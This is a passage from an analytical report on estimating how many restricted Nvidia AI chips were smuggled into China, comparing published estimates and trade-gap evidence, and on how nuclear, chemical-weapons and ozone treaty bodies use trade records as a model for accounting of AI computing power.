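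The rack doesn't prove the case against Megaspeed either. The company that pledged the rack says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, and Megaspeed once used a picture of the same data centre to present its business to investors. But Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware there, according to The Straits Times. Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* reports that Gigabyte says its Malaysian customer is not among the seven companies Washington blacklisted.

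At 2.5 H100e per chip, the rack has about 180 H100e of computing power. Epoch's figure for the GPUs missing from Megaspeed's sites is about 600 times as large, and no one has published serial numbers for those GPUs.

The same data centre holds other restricted hardware that is harder to trace. A company called Shanghai Kezhan disclosed 32 servers with H200s there. Their model names start with a Gigabyte prefix, but the documents don't include serial numbers, so Gigabyte can't look up who bought them. Another borrower listed servers made by Supermicro and Dell. One person told Bloomberg that some servers used at the site had first gone to Aperia, the company in Singapore's fraud case. Supermicro and Dell could test that claim if they had the serial numbers.

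Shanghai Kezhan also appears in a customs document from May 2025, for an $11 million shipment flown from Malaysia to Shanghai. The document describes the goods as "storage chassis", the housings of storage servers, but classifies them under 8471.50, the code for complete servers. The unit price was $264,108, so the shipment contained about 42 units. That price is far too high for housings and about twice what a server with H20s would cost. Lawful H20 sales had also stopped the month before.

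If the Malaysian exporter hid this shipment or declared it under another code, it would account for only about 0.3% of the $3.2 billion gap between the two countries' server statistics. But it shows how a restricted server could enter China's figures under the correct code with a description that concealed what it was.

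## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled in all

Researchers can estimate the total by listing the known cases, deciding how much of each to believe, and guessing what share of all smuggling those cases represent. They can also multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips a typical seller handles. Both methods rely on quantities that nobody has measured, so the top of a published range is typically at least five times the bottom.

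### The first estimates

Before there was much smuggling to count, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, simulated how many chips a concerted smuggling effort could bring into China if American enforcement kept roughly its existing budget. CNAS (2023) estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would enter China illegally in 2024.

That forecast soon looked low. Allen says in *Written Testimony* to the House science committee that there is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. But in mid-2024 The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, and people in each network gave evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One reported order was for 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the eight networks would have sold at least 16,000 chips in total.

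Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. According to CNAS's summary, they simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large batches from server makers and sending some of the chips on to China. Like Epoch's chip counts, the estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from plausible ranges for unknowns such as the number of fronts or the size of an order.

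As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied around 100,000 H100s in all. Grunewald and Fist call these data "patchy and likely unreliable". The total also covers stock on sale in one month, not chips smuggled over a year, so its similarity to the 140,000 estimate is only mild support.

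ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Its own simulation gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) for that year, and it added the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 to reach a total of 452,000. That total counts every chip in the CNAS figure as a full H100, although about a third were probably weaker A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total, 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e, is also too wide. ChinaTalk added the two years' low ends to get the low end and their high ends to get the high end. This method would be right only if the errors in the two years' estimates always went in the same direction and were equally extreme.

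A single case can change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro indictment, which raised it by 30%.

### Epoch AI's list of cases

Epoch AI's April 2026 model starts with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It leaves out diversions that are known to have failed. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together about 90% of the total. Most of the others involve a few thousand chips or fewer.

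The Supermicro figure may be too high. Epoch converts $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or roughly $31,000 a chip. That is close to the average of H100 and B200 prices for the chips alone, but prosecutors gave the value of complete servers. If servers cost 38% more than their chips, as assumed earlier, $2.5 billion would buy about 102,000 H100e.

### Scaling up by the detection rate

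The calculation from cases to a total is simple:

total smuggled = alleged amount × share of it that is accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch's median for accuracy is 80%, which reduces 282,000 to about 226,000 H100e. Dividing this by the detection rate gives the totals in the middle column. The last column replaces the figures for the two largest cases with more cautious ones, explained below.

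| Detection rate | All cases counted in full | Supermicro and Megaspeed at midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 H100e | 192,000 H100e |
| 60% | 376,000 H100e | 255,000 H100e |
| 25% | 902,000 H100e | 613,000 H100e |
| 10% | 2,256,000 H100e | 1,532,000 H100e |

At Epoch's median detection rate of about 25%, the full list gives about 900,000 H100e. Epoch's median from this method is only about 530,000, mainly because it doesn't count the two largest cases in full. It assumes that Supermicro servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion reached China, along with between zero and 50,000 Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoint of each range cuts the list from 282,000 to about 192,000 H100e and the estimated total to 613,000. Epoch also allows for the possibility that the chips in each of the other cases didn't arrive, which probably explains much of the remaining difference.

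Epoch gives two different upper limits for the detection rate. Its main text has a 90% range of 10% to 80%, while a note has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. Epoch probably used the range in the note. If the distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, its median is the square root of the product of the two ends. That gives 24.5% for the range in the note, which matches the stated median, and 28% for the range in the main text. Using 28% would lower the estimate of 530,000 to about 460,000.

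The detection rate is a judgement. Epoch bases it partly on studies suggesting that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. But the rate may be lower because few people are looking. Grunewald and Fist write that the Bureau of Industry and Security had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and that Chinese law and a bilateral agreement reportedly keep the bureau from investigating inside China.

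The formula also applies one detection rate to all smuggling, although large schemes are probably easier to notice. If investigators detect 80% of smuggling on the scale of Supermicro and Megaspeed but only 10% of the rest, the total would be about 400,000 H100e instead of 613,000, using the midpoint estimates for the two large cases. The total could also be higher, because cases take a long time to become public, and a single undiscovered scheme as large as Supermicro's would add over 100,000 H100e.

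### Counting sellers instead

Epoch bases its second estimate on the resale market in China, largely following the CNAS method. For 2024, Epoch assumes there were between 38 and 150 vendors (a 90% range), each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year (a 95% range). If both ranges are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the middle values are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, or 118,000 chips in total. Epoch assumes that around 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the figure to about 144,000. The median of the simulation should be somewhat higher, because a few very large sellers pull up the average.

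For 2025, Epoch widens the range to 20–200 vendors because fewer reporters were counting them. The Financial Times reported that one vendor had sold almost $400 million of chips, so Epoch also allows for much larger sales per vendor from April to July, when the H20 was unavailable. For both years combined, the median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor could overstate how many chips were smuggled, because it counts a chip again each time a vendor resells it. Chinese sellers say they work with several distributors, so a chip may pass through two or three vendors before it reaches its user. Epoch does not mention any deduction for this in its description of the method.

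### Why the combined estimate is 660,000

Epoch then combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion cases. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is closer to the resale median even though the resale estimate has less weight, which seems odd at first.

Epoch explains that averaging draws from two skewed distributions raises the median. Suppose, for example, that each method is equally likely to give 200,000, 600,000 or 1,800,000, so that each has a median of 600,000. Averaging every possible pair gives nine results with a median of 1,000,000, because a high draw raises the average more than a low draw reduces it. Epoch's distributions are less extreme, but part of its 660,000 estimate still comes from this effect rather than from evidence about chips.

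Averaging also narrows the range, as long as the two methods' errors are unrelated. If the errors always moved together and the diversion estimate had 60% of the weight, the median would be about 600,000 H100e and the range would be 200,000 to 1.9 million.

The errors in the two estimates are probably related to some extent. Five cases, totaling only about 9,000 H100e, appear in both of Epoch's lists. The $1 billion of resale contracts reported by the Financial Times may also include many of the servers in the Supermicro case. Both methods rely on the same few newspapers and the same guesses about how many smuggled chips were Blackwells. If a reporter believed a broker who exaggerated, both estimates could be too high.

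The three published totals don't independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024, Epoch uses much of the CNAS vendor model, and both depend heavily on the Supermicro indictment. Slightly more than half of the difference between Epoch's 660,000 and ChinaTalk's 452,000 comes from Epoch's higher estimate of the number of chips, and the rest comes from its assumption that the chips were more powerful.

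Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.1 million H100e from lawful imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would then make up about 20% of the computing power in China at the low end of Epoch's range for smuggling, 37% at the median and almost 60% at the high end.

### Comparison with the trade gap

The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian server statistics provides a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't rely on brokers or prosecutors. In Epoch's version of the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion bought 141,000 H100e, or about 56,000 per billion dollars. At that ratio, the whole gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100e, or 27% of Epoch's median.

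This is about the same as the earlier upper estimate of 176,000. Both assume that the whole gap was smuggled servers declared at the manufacturer's price. This estimate also assumes that half the chips were B200s. Blackwell chips such as the B200 hardly existed outside Nvidia's suppliers before the end of 2024, so any part of the gap from 2024 would represent less computing power. Allowing for the cost of the rest of the server reduces the estimate to about 130,000, and lawful trade could explain some or all of the gap.

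The Malaysian gap and the largest criminal case may cover different chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that OBON, a firm in Bangkok, received Supermicro's servers. He notes that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. If they went from Thailand to China without passing through Malaysia, they are not part of the Malaysian gap, and the gap and the case together could account for up to about 320,000 H100e. For Epoch's median to be right, smugglers would have had to move as many again by other routes or without leaving a record in the trade data or the criminal case.

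Megaspeed imported much of its hardware into Malaysia, so some of its missing chips could be part of the Malaysian gap. Adding the gap to Epoch's list of cases could therefore count some chips twice.

### A much higher estimate from SemiAnalysis

On November 12, 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a far larger figure in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*. Patel and colleagues (2026) write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not counting chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. They cite the firm's own model of chip production and destinations but don't show how it tracks diverted chips. SemiAnalysis also claims that the Commerce Department agrees, but Thomas points out in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang’s Exit* that the firm gave no evidence for this.

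The number of chips depends on what the 1.5 gigawatts includes. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* assumes it covers only the chips' rated power. That would mean 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts each or 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each, equal to 2.1 to 3.8 million H100e. If the figure covers whole data centres, at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, it would mean 750,000 to 1 million chips. If half of those were Hoppers and half were B200s, they would equal 1.3 to 1.75 million H100e.

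The second reading would put SemiAnalysis's estimate near the top of Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis may also be counting most of 2026, whereas Epoch stops at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled from 2024 to 2025, so another ten months could explain much of the difference. On the first reading, the two estimates are hard to reconcile.

### New cases or old ones?

Several large allegations have appeared since Epoch published its model. The Earthmade indictment adds over $300 million, or about 8,000 H100e if all of it was spent on H100 servers, which hardly changes the total. The allegation that matters to the total is of about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion, reported in The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* and in later accounts of that report.

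Most of these 240,000 chips would probably not be on Epoch's list, judging by their models. They were mostly H100s and H200s, while Epoch assumes that 80% of the missing Megaspeed chips were B200s. Epoch's list could include perhaps 80,000 older chips: about 10,000 from Megaspeed, 40,000 from Supermicro and 30,000 from the smaller cases. Even if the network had handled all of those, about 160,000 of its chips would not be on the list.

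The dollar figures suggest the opposite. If the $7.5 billion includes the imports through Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, as it seems to in Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*, less than $1 billion came from other sources. Epoch would then have already considered most of the hardware. The dollar breakdown and the list of chip models can't both be right.

Even if 160,000 of the chips are new, the claim is a reason to raise the estimate somewhat, as ChinaTalk did after the Supermicro indictment, but not to double it. It would be a mistake to multiply the new chips by the same factor as the earlier cases, giving a total of about 1.4 million H100e, because the detection rate already allows for cases that nobody had found by April 2026. If the true total was 660,000, Epoch's original list had captured about a third of it, after the 20% reduction for accuracy. Adding the new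 chips would raise that share to just over half, which is still within Epoch's range for detection.

According to the Korean outlet iNews24, sources told the Financial Times that a large share of the $4.6 billion of hardware that Speedmatrix imported from Aivres went to China. Epoch allows for at most 50,000 diverted Megaspeed chips, which it values at about $1.7 billion, or 37% of the value of those imports. If more than that share went to China, Epoch's upper limit is too low.

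### The totals side by side

The table gives the main figures in the same unit. The first five rows cover particular shipments, routes or networks, so their figures should be lower than the estimates of all smuggling.

| Evidence | Period | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shipments traced by C4ADS | 2023–25 | About 500 |
| Amounts that American prosecutors say reached China | 2023–25 | 23,000 to 38,000 |
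| Financial Times' resale contracts | Three months of 2025 | About 44,000 |
| Malaysia–China trade gap | 2024–25 | 0 to 180,000 |
| The Information's network | Since 2023 | Up to 240,000 |
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch | 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| SemiAnalysis | Probably to late 2026 | 1.3 to 3.8 million |

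The prosecutors' row counts only $510 million of the Supermicro servers, plus the Earthmade, Hao Global and Florida cases. That is a small fraction of the modelled totals, but the trade gap, the newspaper contracts and the Megaspeed inventory each allow for tens of thousands of H100e or more. Together they make a total in the hundreds of thousands plausible. They also mostly point to the same region, with Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia recurring in court files, trade statistics and press reports. The main exceptions are the shipments through Vietnam and India in commercial databases.

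The sources agree less well on timing. Epoch estimates 480,000 H100e for 2025, or 120,000 per quarter on average. The Financial Times found 44,000 in a quarter when the H20 was unavailable and buyers had the strongest reason to turn to smugglers. The newspaper described its figure as a minimum, but if Epoch's estimate is right, the newspaper must have missed well over half of the trade.

### Nvidia's position and the case for a low total

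*Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a lawmaker who says Huang was under oath when he conceded in December 2026 that some chips had been diverted. Huang gave no number in that concession or in his defence of Megaspeed.

Grunewald reports that Nvidia also says it later visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. If so, Epoch's second-largest case should be excluded. With Supermicro still at its midpoint, the remaining cases would imply a total of about 435,000 H100e at a 25% detection rate. But Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in those warehouses, and two of the eight data centre operators it claimed to have visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Deutscher adds that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million worth of chips after putting the company on an internal block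 list, so Nvidia's controls were evidently unreliable.

The lowest official figure comes from American officials, who estimated in July 2025 that China had about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips. A sceptic can reach a similar number by counting only the chips that prosecutors specifically say reached China. The sceptic would argue that the model-based estimates rely too heavily on brokers' boasts and missing inventory, and then multiply those figures by four.

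Evidence of how much computing power Chinese companies use doesn't establish how many chips were smuggled. An Omdia analyst quoted in The Korea Times says Chinese developers still train their models on leading Nvidia chips, but they could be renting those chips abroad. ChinaTalk's separate estimate, based on the needs of Chinese AI models, was 2.8 million H100e, the same as its count of supply. Removing all 452,000 smuggled H100e from that count would leave about 2.35 million, well within the needs-based estimate's 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

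A total below 100,000 H100e seems unlikely. If only about 30,000 had reached China, American prosecutors would have found nearly all of them, despite having few officers in Asia and none who could investigate freely in China. Loan papers also revealed the rack of 72 Blackwells in Shanghai without any prosecution. The evidence for choosing between 300,000 and 1 million is weak.

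## How existing treaty bodies use trade records

Governments already report trade in some goods to international bodies, which check the reports for signs of diversion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks reports on nuclear material and equipment, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks those on toxic chemicals and their ingredients, and the secretariat of the Montreal Protocol checks those on substances that damage the ozone layer. All three compare the sender's report with the receiver's and can ask governments to explain a difference. The IAEA and OPCW can also send inspectors.

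### Nuclear material accounting

Under the IAEA's standard agreement for states that have renounced nuclear weapons, published in 1972, a state must account for all its nuclear material. It divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", and the operator of each area records everything that enters or leaves. The state reports these changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time the operator also measures everything on site, and the IAEA compares the result with the books:

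material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Receipts here include material produced on site, and shipments include measured losses and waste. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left according to its books. If the physical count is 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

Material unaccounted for is rarely zero in plants that handle powders and liquids, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA therefore checks whether measurement error could explain the figure, and compares it with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which someone could possibly make a nuclear explosive (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium).

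In very large plants, accounting alone can't detect the loss of one significant quantity. The IAEA's standard for measurement uncertainty at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel is about 1%. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also needs seals, cameras and inspectors to detect losses that accounting would miss.

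Honest records can still contain large errors, as Japan's Tokai plant shows. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that the plant's measured plutonium output since 1977 was 206 kg, or about 3%, below the expected amount. After further analysis, it reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg. Much of the rest had gone into waste or had been expected only because the original estimates of plutonium in the spent fuel were too high.

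### Nuclear trade

When nuclear material moves between countries, the sender and the receiver both report it, and the receiver can measure what arrives. Both figures cover the same containers, so a mismatch between them, called a "shipper/receiver difference", is much easier to investigate than a gap between two countries' annual trade totals. For larger transfers, the exporting state must also notify the IAEA at least two weeks before anyone packs the material.

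A shipment can still go unreported if the importing state says nothing. In 2003, Iran acknowledged that it had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds in 1991 without telling the IAEA. It argued that the quantity was too small to report, but the IAEA disagreed. After Iran admitted the import, inspectors could ask to see the material, and they learned that Iran had turned most of one compound into uranium metal.

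Accounts of nuclear material reveal little about a secret enrichment plant under construction, because the plant needs equipment long before it needs uranium. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol (1997), which is now in force in about 140 states. Every quarter, these states report their exports of listed equipment and materials, such as centrifuge parts and nuclear-grade graphite. Each report gives the item, quantity, date and intended place of use. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery within 60 days.

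The importing state has to report these imports only if the IAEA asks, so its reports can't expose an export that the sender concealed unless the IAEA already has some reason to ask about it. The list also leaves out many goods with ordinary industrial uses, such as carbon fibre and most vacuum pumps.

The IAEA partly fills these gaps with open sources, including trade statistics and information that companies volunteer about suspicious orders. It combines them with declarations, satellite images and inspection results to judge whether a state's account of its nuclear programme is complete. One HS code may cover both centrifuge parts and ordinary machinery, which is the same difficulty as with AI chips. A jump in imports is weak evidence by itself, but it can give analysts a reason to ask a question or request access to a site.

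### How states declare traded chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each member state to "make annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities", as quoted in OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The Convention sorts these chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, and Schedule 2 covers weapon ingredients that industry uses in moderate amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as triethanolamine, which is used in cosmetics and cement additives.

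For Schedules 2 and 3, a state adds up its companies' trade in each chemical with each partner country over the year. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a state has to declare its imports or exports of a Schedule 3 chemical if they exceed 30 tonnes in total. The thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals range from 1 kg to 1 tonne. The declaration doesn't name companies or list individual shipments.

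The trade figures come from companies, traders or customs offices, depending on the country. In Britain, the national authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. In a questionnaire, the OPCW (2017) asked member states whether their trade data came from producers, importers, customs officials, end users or licences, among other sources. Even when two governments report honestly, one may therefore be using a manufacturer's sales records and the other a customs office's files.

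### Seven in ten transfers don't match

The OPCW compares what importing and exporting countries declare each year, and most of the declarations disagree. For 2023, member states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the thresholds, where a transfer is a year's trade in one chemical between two countries. The OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567 of them (70%). It counts a discrepancy only if the two declarations differ by more than the threshold, so the share that matched exactly must be below 30%.

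Deliberate concealment is very unlikely to explain most of these cases. They involve 89 states, nearly half of the Convention's 193 members. The rate has also hardly changed. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) puts it at 71% for 2019 (581 of 817 transfers) and describes earlier rates as similar. The published totals don't show the cause of each discrepancy, but the OPCW's advice to governments describes many ways honest declarations can disagree.

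The examples below come from the handbook and from OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022).

| Cause | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | "1,500 tonnes" means 1.5 tonnes in some countries | A thousandfold difference |
| Similar names | One state declares 40 tonnes of dimethyl phosphite, the other 40 tonnes of diethyl phosphite | Two discrepancies from one trade |
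| Shipment at year end | The goods leave in December and arrive in January | A discrepancy in each year |
| Threshold applied to each company | The exporting state leaves out small traders and declares 1.2 tonnes, while the importer declares 2.6 | A gap of 1.4 tonnes |
| Mixtures | One state declares 58 tonnes of a flame retardant, the other its two ingredients, 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes | Three discrepancies, though the weights agree |

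In the mixture example, the two governments' declarations can differ even when both are accurate, because the flame retardant and each of its ingredients have separate identification numbers. The 70% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much chemical is missing. It also gives a small difference in a very large trade the same weight as a trade that one side never declared.

In 2008 the member states agreed on voluntary definitions to reduce such disagreements. An import is the physical movement of a chemical into a country, excluding transit. The importer should name the country that dispatched the chemical, even if it was made elsewhere, and the exporter should name the intended destination, not transit countries. These definitions remove the mismatch between origin and destination that makes China's and Malaysia's server statistics hard to compare. But the discrepancy rates for 2019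 and 2023 suggest that common definitions are far from enough, at least while they remain voluntary.

Declarations of Schedule 1 chemical transfers match much more often. Of the 29 transfers declared for 2023, 28 matched, and the remaining one had been notified and declared only by the receiving state. Both states must normally notify the OPCW of each transfer at least 30 days in advance, so they have agreed on the chemical, the quantity and the partner before anything moves. The small number of transfers must also help, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

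### What follows from a discrepancy

When two states' trade declarations don't match, the OPCW writes to both and asks them to check their figures. Its handbook suggests that a government first look for errors in its own declaration, then compare the disputed trade with other discrepancies and with earlier years. For example, if the letter lists a missing import of 60 tonnes from one country and an unexpected import of 60 tonnes from another, the two entries may well describe one shipment. The government can then consult its customs office, check with the companies and finally contact the other state.

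Confidentiality often makes discrepancies harder to resolve. Some states cannot legally share companies' trade data with other governments, so their officials may be able to give only hints, such as the port or the approximate date of arrival. The OPCW gives each discrepancy a reference key so that officials can discuss it by email without naming the chemical or the countries. It can also pass confidential messages between officials through a secure system.

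A government that finds an error amends its declaration. If it finds none, it can choose "not identified" on the reply form, which confirms its original figure and leaves the discrepancy in place. The guidance sets no penalty for this. A discrepancy therefore starts an inquiry that may end without an answer, and a smuggled shipment could go unnoticed among hundreds of clerical errors.

### Licences for ozone-depleting substances

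The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each controlled substance a country may consume in a year. It defines consumption by a formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has therefore consumed 70. An error in either trade figure can make a country appear to be within its limit when it isn't, because understated imports and overstated exports both make consumption look lower.

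Governments report these quantities by the end of each September for the previous year. A 1997 amendment also requires them to license imports and exports of the controlled substances. Officials therefore have a chance to stop a shipment before it leaves, instead of only learning about it afterwards from an annual report.

The protocol's secretariat adds up what exporters report sending to each country and passes the total to the importing government, which can compare it with its own records. In 2012 the parties added a form on which importers can name the countries their supplies came from, but they made it voluntary, so an exporting government may have no importer's figure to check against its own.

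The UN Environment Programme runs another voluntary scheme, called "informal prior informed consent". Before goods are shipped, an official in the exporting country asks a counterpart in the importing country whether the buyer is registered and whether the proposed import fits within its quota. If not, the exporting country can refuse the licence. The check takes little more than an email and can expose a false buyer, but it works only if both governments take part and the exporter has applied for a licence.

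Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol, but its records did not reveal a large breach. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Comparing import and export records would have helped little if the gas was made and used in the same country.

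### What makes the records useful

The OPCW knows which states are legally required to submit declarations, so it can tell when one is overdue and follow up. In 2024, 102 states submitted declarations on past activities, 76 of them by the deadline. When a row is missing from ordinary trade statistics, an analyst may not know whether there was no trade, the government withheld the figure or traders used another code.

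These bodies have also pushed for product codes that fit their purpose, but new codes take years. In a recommendation on chemical weapons, the World Customs Organization (WCO, 1996), which maintains the HS codes, acknowledged a request for separate codes and noted that formal amendments would take several years. More recently, it invited countries to create national codes for chemicals added to Schedule 1 in June 2020 and for some heavily traded Schedule 2 chemicals. The Montreal Protocol's limits on hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, took effect in 2019, but the main gases did not receive their own international codes until 2022.

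OPCW's *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals* (2022) gives customs officers and companies the customs codes for 49 chemicals. But a code may not show which chemical was shipped. Two Schedule 3 chemicals, ethyldiethanolamine and methyldiethanolamine, share the code 2922.17, and the handbook lists this as a possible cause of discrepancies. Declarations therefore identify chemicals by a separate, more precise registry number.

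The OPCW's right to ask questions matters because most differences have ordinary explanations that only the people who compiled the figures can find. If one country reports 20 tonnes and the other reports 100, an outside researcher can only list possible causes, while the OPCW can get the government concerned to look through the companies' returns.

Questions are of limited use when a government lies, so inspection becomes essential. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA inspectors took samples that showed it had done so several times. Syria has had to amend its original chemical weapons declaration 20 times after inquiries by the OPCW, adding a production plant and six chemical agents it had left out. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had raised were still unresolved.

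Routine inspections also turn up many ordinary mistakes. The OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 2024 and in 108 cases recommended adding information to the declaration. Three other sites turned out not to be subject to inspection because their declarations had been filled in wrongly. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainty" in any of the 200 inspections, although 11 raised issues that needed further attention.

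OPCW inspectors visited about 4% of some 5,000 eligible sites in 2024. They visit plants rather than trading companies. Under the OPCW's rules, a site that only imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical doesn't have to declare itself, so a middleman's warehouse isn't subject to routine inspection. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member state, but none did in 2024.

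## Could trade records support an international account of AI chips?

An international account of AI chips would state how much AI computing power each country holds on a given date, in a form that other governments could check. Nuclear accounting does something similar for plutonium and uranium. Trade records could supply some of the figures for AI chips, but at present their errors could hide as much computing power as a leading AI company uses. Published proposals rely more on chip registers and inspections, which trade data could help check.

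### The stock equation

For any country and any period:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Every term is in H100 equivalents (H100e), and exports include undeclared chips. Each term comes from different records, some much better than others.

| Term | Records that supply it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | The previous account, or an inventory | Large at first, but less important each year as newer chips outweigh it |
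| Production | Company accounts, supplies of dies and memory | Usually within a factor of 1.5 for one model in one quarter; estimates for Huawei in 2025 run from 70,000 to 560,000 H100e |
| Imports | Customs statistics, shipment records | About a factor of three when only the dollar value is known |
| Exports | Customs statistics, export permits | China records six times as much server trade from Malaysia as Malaysia does |
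| Retirements | Owners' private records | Small, since chips over two years old hold only about 16% of the computing power delivered |

Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, apart from goods in transit, so the total number of chips depends only on production and retirements. Company accounts are a better source for that total than customs data. You and colleagues base their production estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei on such accounts. Trade records matter for dividing the total among countries.

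The national figures should then add up to the world total. If chipmakers had produced 20 million H100e and all governments together declared 19 million, a million would be missing, although the sum wouldn't show where.

The equation works badly for Taiwan, which makes nearly all the chips and exports most of them. Suppose Taiwan made 10 million H100e in a year and exported 9.8 million. A 1% error in the export figure would change the estimate of how many stayed in Taiwan from 200,000 to either 102,000 or 298,000. Any country that re-exports most of the chips it imports has the same problem.

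### Malaysia's stock at the end of 2025

Malaysia is easier to account for, because it makes none of the leading AI chips and had very few before 2024. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were $3.4 million in March 2023. A year's exports at that rate would have been worth about 1,000 H100e, so the opening stock at the end of 2023 is close to zero. Retirements over the next two years were probably close to zero too.

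Taiwan's exports to Malaysia were $402 million in March 2024 and $1,874 million in March 2025, but the second figure was probably unusually high because buyers were hurrying to beat the AI Diffusion Rule. If we assume that Malaysia's imports averaged $0.4 billion a month in 2024 and $1 billion a month in 2025, they totaled $16.8 billion. Over the same two years, Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, while China recorded $3.8 billion.

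| Term | Low case (H100e) | High case (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 | 0 |
| Production | 0 | 0 |
| Imports | 326,000 | 783,000 |
| Exports | 98,000 | 33,000 |
| Retirements | 0 | 0 |
| Closing stock | 228,000 | 750,000 |

The low case assumes that all the AI servers held H100s, that a quarter of the import value was ordinary machines, and that China's figure for the trade is right. The high case assumes that every import was an AI server, that the servers bought in 2025 held B200s at the lowest price used earlier, that Malaysia's export figure is right, and that the exported servers also held B200s.

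The high figure is more than three times the low one, and both may leave out hardware shipped from outside Taiwan. The Financial Times reports that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had imported $4.6 billion of hardware from one American server maker by December 2025. That would add 119,000 to 253,000 H100e, or fewer if some of those machines shipped from Taiwan and are already in the total. Import licences can't be used to check these figures, because Malaysia doesn't require them for AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

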